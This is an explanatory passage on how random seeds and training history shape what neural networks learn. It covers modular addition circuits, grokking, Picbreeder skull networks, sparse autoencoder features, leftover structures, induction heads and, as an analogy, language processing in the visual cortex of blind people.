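Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that clock and pizza are versions of one method. They compared this method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

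A prime number such as 59 has no smaller factors to supply such clues, but McCracken and colleagues propose that each frequency supplies an approximate clue. A unit responds when the answer is in a group of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, and the groups from several frequencies overlap only at the right answer. They predict that the number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus, so squaring the modulus only about doubles that number. The number they counted in clock, pizza and simpler networks grew this way.

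A description can fit two mechanisms by leaving out their differences, so this doesn't settle whether the networks work alike. In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded one of the original clock networks and one of the pizza networks and examined the signals that reach the first layer of units after attention. For a given frequency, a clock should place every pair of inputs on the edge of a circle, while a pizza should spread them over a disc. Both networks produced discs, and the two discs were nearly identical. Hundreds of other networks with different seeds showed the same similarity.

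This is strong evidence that the two kinds of network differ less than Zhong and colleagues thought. The scores they measured still differ, but that now looks more like a difference of degree. The architecture can still change the internal geometry. When a network received its two inputs side by side instead of added together, the disc became a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

The seed has a clearer effect on individual units. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 units to add modulo 23, which allows 11 frequencies. Every unit begins with a random mixture of all of them. The frequency that starts strongest and best aligned between the unit's input and output weights grows fastest and comes to dominate. The starting weights therefore determine which frequency each unit learns, but with 512 units, the network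 as a whole still learns all 11.

Networks that learn how to place the numbers typically use only three to seven frequencies, so chance can also affect which ones the whole network uses. One network that Zhong and colleagues studied relied on frequencies 3, 17 and 44. A retrained copy would probably use several frequencies too, but not necessarily those three. The choice isn't completely random, since McCracken and colleagues found that networks adding modulo 66 favoured frequencies that divide 66.

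### Sudden and steady learning

Modular addition is also the best-known example of grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but becomes accurate on new ones much later and quite suddenly. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) found that features improve gradually from early in training, well before this jump in accuracy, although one explanation of grokking is that learning is lazy at first and becomes rich only at the jump. He et al. describe one stage of memorisation followed by two of generalisation. Weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution in the first generalisation stage and refines the frequencies in the second.

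Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, asked whether networks that learn suddenly end up different from those that improve steadily. They produced both kinds by varying the scale of the starting weights while keeping the data, architecture and weight decay the same. In modular addition, both kinds developed units that each responded mainly to one frequency.

Their second task was to classify small grids of up and down arrows, a standard model of magnetism, as ordered or disordered. Both kinds of network learned to compute the grid's energy, which depends on how many neighbouring arrows point in opposite directions. But the team had chosen training examples that favoured energy over other clues, so the shared result is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems.

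The networks differed in how many weights they needed. The team removed the smallest weights and measured how quickly accuracy fell. In modular addition, steadily trained networks could lose more of their weights than grokked ones, especially if their starting weights had been very small. When weight decay was also stronger, removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy by 5%, though by then the pattern of one frequency per unit was breaking down. *Same features, different encodings*, a 2025 conference talk by Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton, adds handwritten digits as a third task and reports that efficiency can differ by up to a factor of ten between networks with the same features.

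The starting weights have this effect only in some settings. It disappeared when the batch size rose from 64 to 200, and it never appeared in the magnetism task. Where it does occur, an engineer trying to shrink the network would notice it immediately, even though a list of the network's features would not reveal it.

How much the seed affects the path of learning also depends on the training recipe. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained networks from 40 seeds on several tasks. In modular addition, some runs became accurate thousands of epochs before others. All 40 ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 went through the same sequence of stages. When the team removed the shortcut connections and the rescaling of layer outputs, which normally keep training stable, the runs varied. Stabilising the training of the grokking networks made them less sensitive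 to their seeds and much quicker to generalise.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images, chose one or more as parents and got a new set of slightly altered offspring. Each image came from a small network that took a pixel's position as input and returned its colour. Because each network produces only one picture, researchers can also display the response of every unit inside it as a picture.

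*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that have the same architecture and draw skulls that look the same. One was evolved on Picbreeder. The other started from new random weights and was trained by gradient descent to reproduce the first network's skull. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the units show irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only in the final output.

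In the evolved network, changing one weight opened the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink. In the trained network, such changes produced meaningless distortions of the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation "fractured", because it draws the two sides of the face separately, and "entangled", because parts that should be independent affect each other. They suspect that large language models have the same problem, and that it makes them worse at learning and at handling unfamiliar material.

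Unlike with the BERT models, no unusual test could expose this difference, because the pixels are the only inputs and both networks colour them the same way. Finding it requires looking inside the networks or changing their weights.

Kumar and colleagues think that the order of discovery explains much of the difference. The skull image's ancestors became symmetric between the 20th and 36th rounds of breeding, then came to resemble a face, and later became a skull, with each step building on the one before. Gradient descent trained a network directly on the finished picture, and nothing in that process required it to learn symmetry first.

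The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because Picbreeder's networks also grew from small to large, and people chose which ones had offspring. Visitors probably kept breeding from images whose offspring were interesting, which would directly favour networks that change in orderly ways. Earlier work supports part of the team's account. When researchers used Picbreeder's evolutionary method to reach a fixed target picture, with no people choosing, the resulting networks were more bloated than the originals. This suggests that aiming at a fixed target matters more than using gradient descent. Training a network by gradient descent on the skull's ancestors in order would test the effect of order more directly.

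Another objection is that the trained network might only look like a patchwork because a tidy set of features is spread across many units. Kumar and colleagues tried other ways of combining the units, and changed the weights in random directions instead of one at a time. The trained network still looked disordered, and the evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways.

It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond this set-up. A network trained to draw only one skull gains nothing from learning that skulls are symmetric, and Kumar and colleagues accept that training on very many skulls might produce a more unified solution. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions to this kind of task, but only in networks with a narrow range of depths and connection patterns.

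The evidence from language models is weaker because it comes only from their answers. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. This could mean that it had separate mechanisms for adding different things, or one unreliable mechanism. GPT-4 got such sums right, which could mean that the mechanisms had merged or that separate ones had each improved.

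If the internal difference matters, it should affect what the networks can learn next. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a follow-up that also uses Picbreeder networks, argues that networks with such representations better retain what they have learned when they are trained on something new.

### Features that depend on the tool's random seed

Researchers can't display a language model's units as pictures, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. They therefore use sparse autoencoders, separate networks meant to split a model's activity into simpler features. Each feature is a direction in the space of possible activity. An autoencoder might have tens of thousands of features, and it learns to rebuild the activity at any moment by adding up a few of them. One feature might be active on percentage signs and another on words such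 as "often" and "sometimes".

An autoencoder has random starting weights of its own. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the seed. They matched the two autoencoders' features as closely as possible and counted a matched pair as shared if the features' input directions and their output directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features when each had 32,768 on a layer of the small model Pythia-160M, and 30% when each had about 131,000 on a layer of Llama 3 8B.

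Using more seeds helped only a little. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features made sense to a human reader, including one that was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A researcher who trained a single autoencoder would probably miss many meaningful features that would have appeared with another seed.

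*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that its autoencoders were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies used fewer features and an older design, and they confirm that both increase the overlap between seeds, as does longer training.

All this variation comes from the autoencoders, because the language model was the same every time. The results don't show that two language models trained from different seeds would have different features. To test that, researchers would need to train several models and several autoencoders on each. If autoencoders trained on different models agreed roughly as often as those trained on the same model, the models' histories would explain little of the disagreement.

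Part of the disagreement between autoencoders comes from how researchers count matches. Suppose some of a model's activity varies in three dimensions. One autoencoder describes it with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another uses (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔), which are also at right angles to each other. Both sets span the same space, but the highest cosine similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67, so none of them match under the 0.7 rule.

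*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that recur across autoencoders trained with different seeds carry most of the information needed to rebuild the model's activity and predict its output. The features that don't recur have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of how a text is written. As a group, though, they reflect a space that is much the same from seed to seed, which each autoencoder divides up differently.

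One autoencoder's list of a model's features can be good evidence that a feature is present and matters, if changing that feature changes the model's answers in the expected way. But a feature's absence from the list is not good evidence that the model lacks it. Some researchers had hoped that autoencoders could list every feature, which might let them verify, for example, that a model will never lie.

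### Structures left over from training

Naomi Saphra, who worked with Hu and Chen on the study of 40 seeds, argued in a 2023 essay, *Interpretability Creationism*, that asking what a structure in a finished network is for can mislead researchers. The structure may have helped earlier in training but do nothing now, much as some animal traits make sense only in light of evolution. Someone who studies only the finished network may invent a purpose for the structure.

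Omkar Ranadive and colleagues reported a likely example in the same year. Networks that classify photographs contain some units that respond mainly to one class, and earlier studies had found that removing these units from a finished network does little harm. Ranadive and colleagues found that such units are most common in the first few epochs, when removing them does harm the network. Discouraging these units at the start of training damaged the final network, but doing so later had little effect.

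The pizza networks may offer another example. One of them had three circles that could do the task alone with 99.7% accuracy, but its weights also contained three more. The pizza method works poorly for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of a circle, and each extra circle placed such pairs from one of the main circles next to each other. The extra circles alone got only 16.7% of sums right. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that they formed early to correct the main circles' mistakes, and that weight decay later shrank them until they hardly mattered.

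The obvious reply to Saphra is that researchers can test what a finished network uses by removing or changing a part and seeing whether the answers change. This is a good reply to the claim that history is always necessary. If removing a circle ruins the network's addition, the network uses that circle now, whatever it did earlier.

When removing a part does no visible harm, the result is harder to interpret. The test may not include the inputs for which the part matters. With all six circles, the pizza network was 100% accurate, so the extra circles still added 0.3 percentage points, or about 10 of the 3,481 possible sums. Another part may also take over. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues disabled the attention heads in GPT-2 that copy a name into a sentence, and other heads partly replaced them. A part can also be useless for the current task but still affect later learning, like the traces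 of German in the speech models that had switched to French.

Saphra's argument is strongest for claims about why a structure exists, because researchers can't settle those claims by experimenting on the finished network. They therefore need different evidence for different kinds of claim.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This network uses a circle of frequency 17 to add | Changes to the finished network |
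| Its extra circles once corrected mistakes | Checkpoints, with the circles removed at each one |
| Networks trained this way combine several frequencies | Several seeds |
| Smaller starting weights make a network easier to shrink | Several seeds at each starting scale |
| Finding symmetry early made the evolved skull network orderly | Training runs that differ only in the order of learning |

Checkpoints from a single run show when a structure appeared, but not whether it had to appear. Comparing several finished networks shows what usually happens but not how, so testing Zhong and colleagues' conjecture about the extra circles requires checkpoints. Showing that pizza networks generally develop this way would require checkpoints from several seeds.

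### What recurs across runs

There is good evidence that many findings carry over from one training run to another. Hundreds of networks trained on modular addition ended up with much the same geometry. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that transformer language models with at least two layers reliably develop induction heads. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. They form in a fairly short period early in training, when the models also become much better at using earlier text.

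Individual units recur far less often. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds and found that only 1% to 5% of the units had close counterparts in the other models. The units with counterparts were usually easy to interpret. This fits the results from modular addition, where the frequency a unit responds to depends on chance but the network as a whole still adds in much the same way.

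An explanation is more likely to apply to a retrained network if it describes a method or a shared space of activity than if it refers to particular units. However, the comparisons mostly involve networks with similar architectures trained on the same kind of data. They show that the seed often has little effect on the general method, but they don't show that very different learners would also arrive at it.

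### Language in the visual cortex of blind people

A brain area's usual role can be a poor guide to what it does in someone with an unusual history. Marina Bedny and colleagues reported in 2011 that parts of the visual cortex respond to spoken language in adults born blind. These parts responded more strongly to sentences than to lists of unconnected words, as the brain's usual language areas do.

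A brain scan can show that an area is active during a task, but not that the task depends on it. The activity could be a side effect, like a structure in a network that no longer does anything. Researchers have tested this by interfering with the area. In 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the visual cortex of people who had been blind from an early age, and the pulses caused errors in reading Braille. The same pulses did not disrupt sighted people's ability to read raised letters by touch. In 2004 Amir Amedi and colleagues found that such pulses also made blind people worse at thinking of a verb to go with a noun they had heard, a task that involves no touch.

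A woman blind from birth lost her ability to read Braille after strokes damaged the visual cortex on both sides of her brain, although her sense of touch seemed normal. Together with the magnetic pulse results, this is good evidence that the visual cortex contributes to reading and language in some blind people. It is less clear how much this area contributes to understanding ordinary speech.

To learn how the visual cortex comes to respond to speech in blind people, researchers have to compare people with different histories. In 2012 Bedny and colleagues found that the visual cortex responded more to sentences than to backwards speech in people born blind, but not in people who lost their sight at nine or later. In 2015 they reported the response to speech in blind children as young as four, so it doesn't depend on years of reading Braille. These studies compare different people at different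 ages, whereas checkpoints record a single network as it learns.

Blind and sighted people's brains have received very different input, so the difference between them is also unlike a difference between random seeds. A closer comparison is with the two-pathway network, in which blocking one input early on changed which pathway performed the task. Researchers disagree about how much the visual cortex itself changes. Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in 2023 that supposed cases of reorganisation mostly reflect pre-existing abilities and connections that the loss of a sense made stronger or easier to detect. On that view, blindness reveals or strengthens a role in language that the visual cortex could already play.
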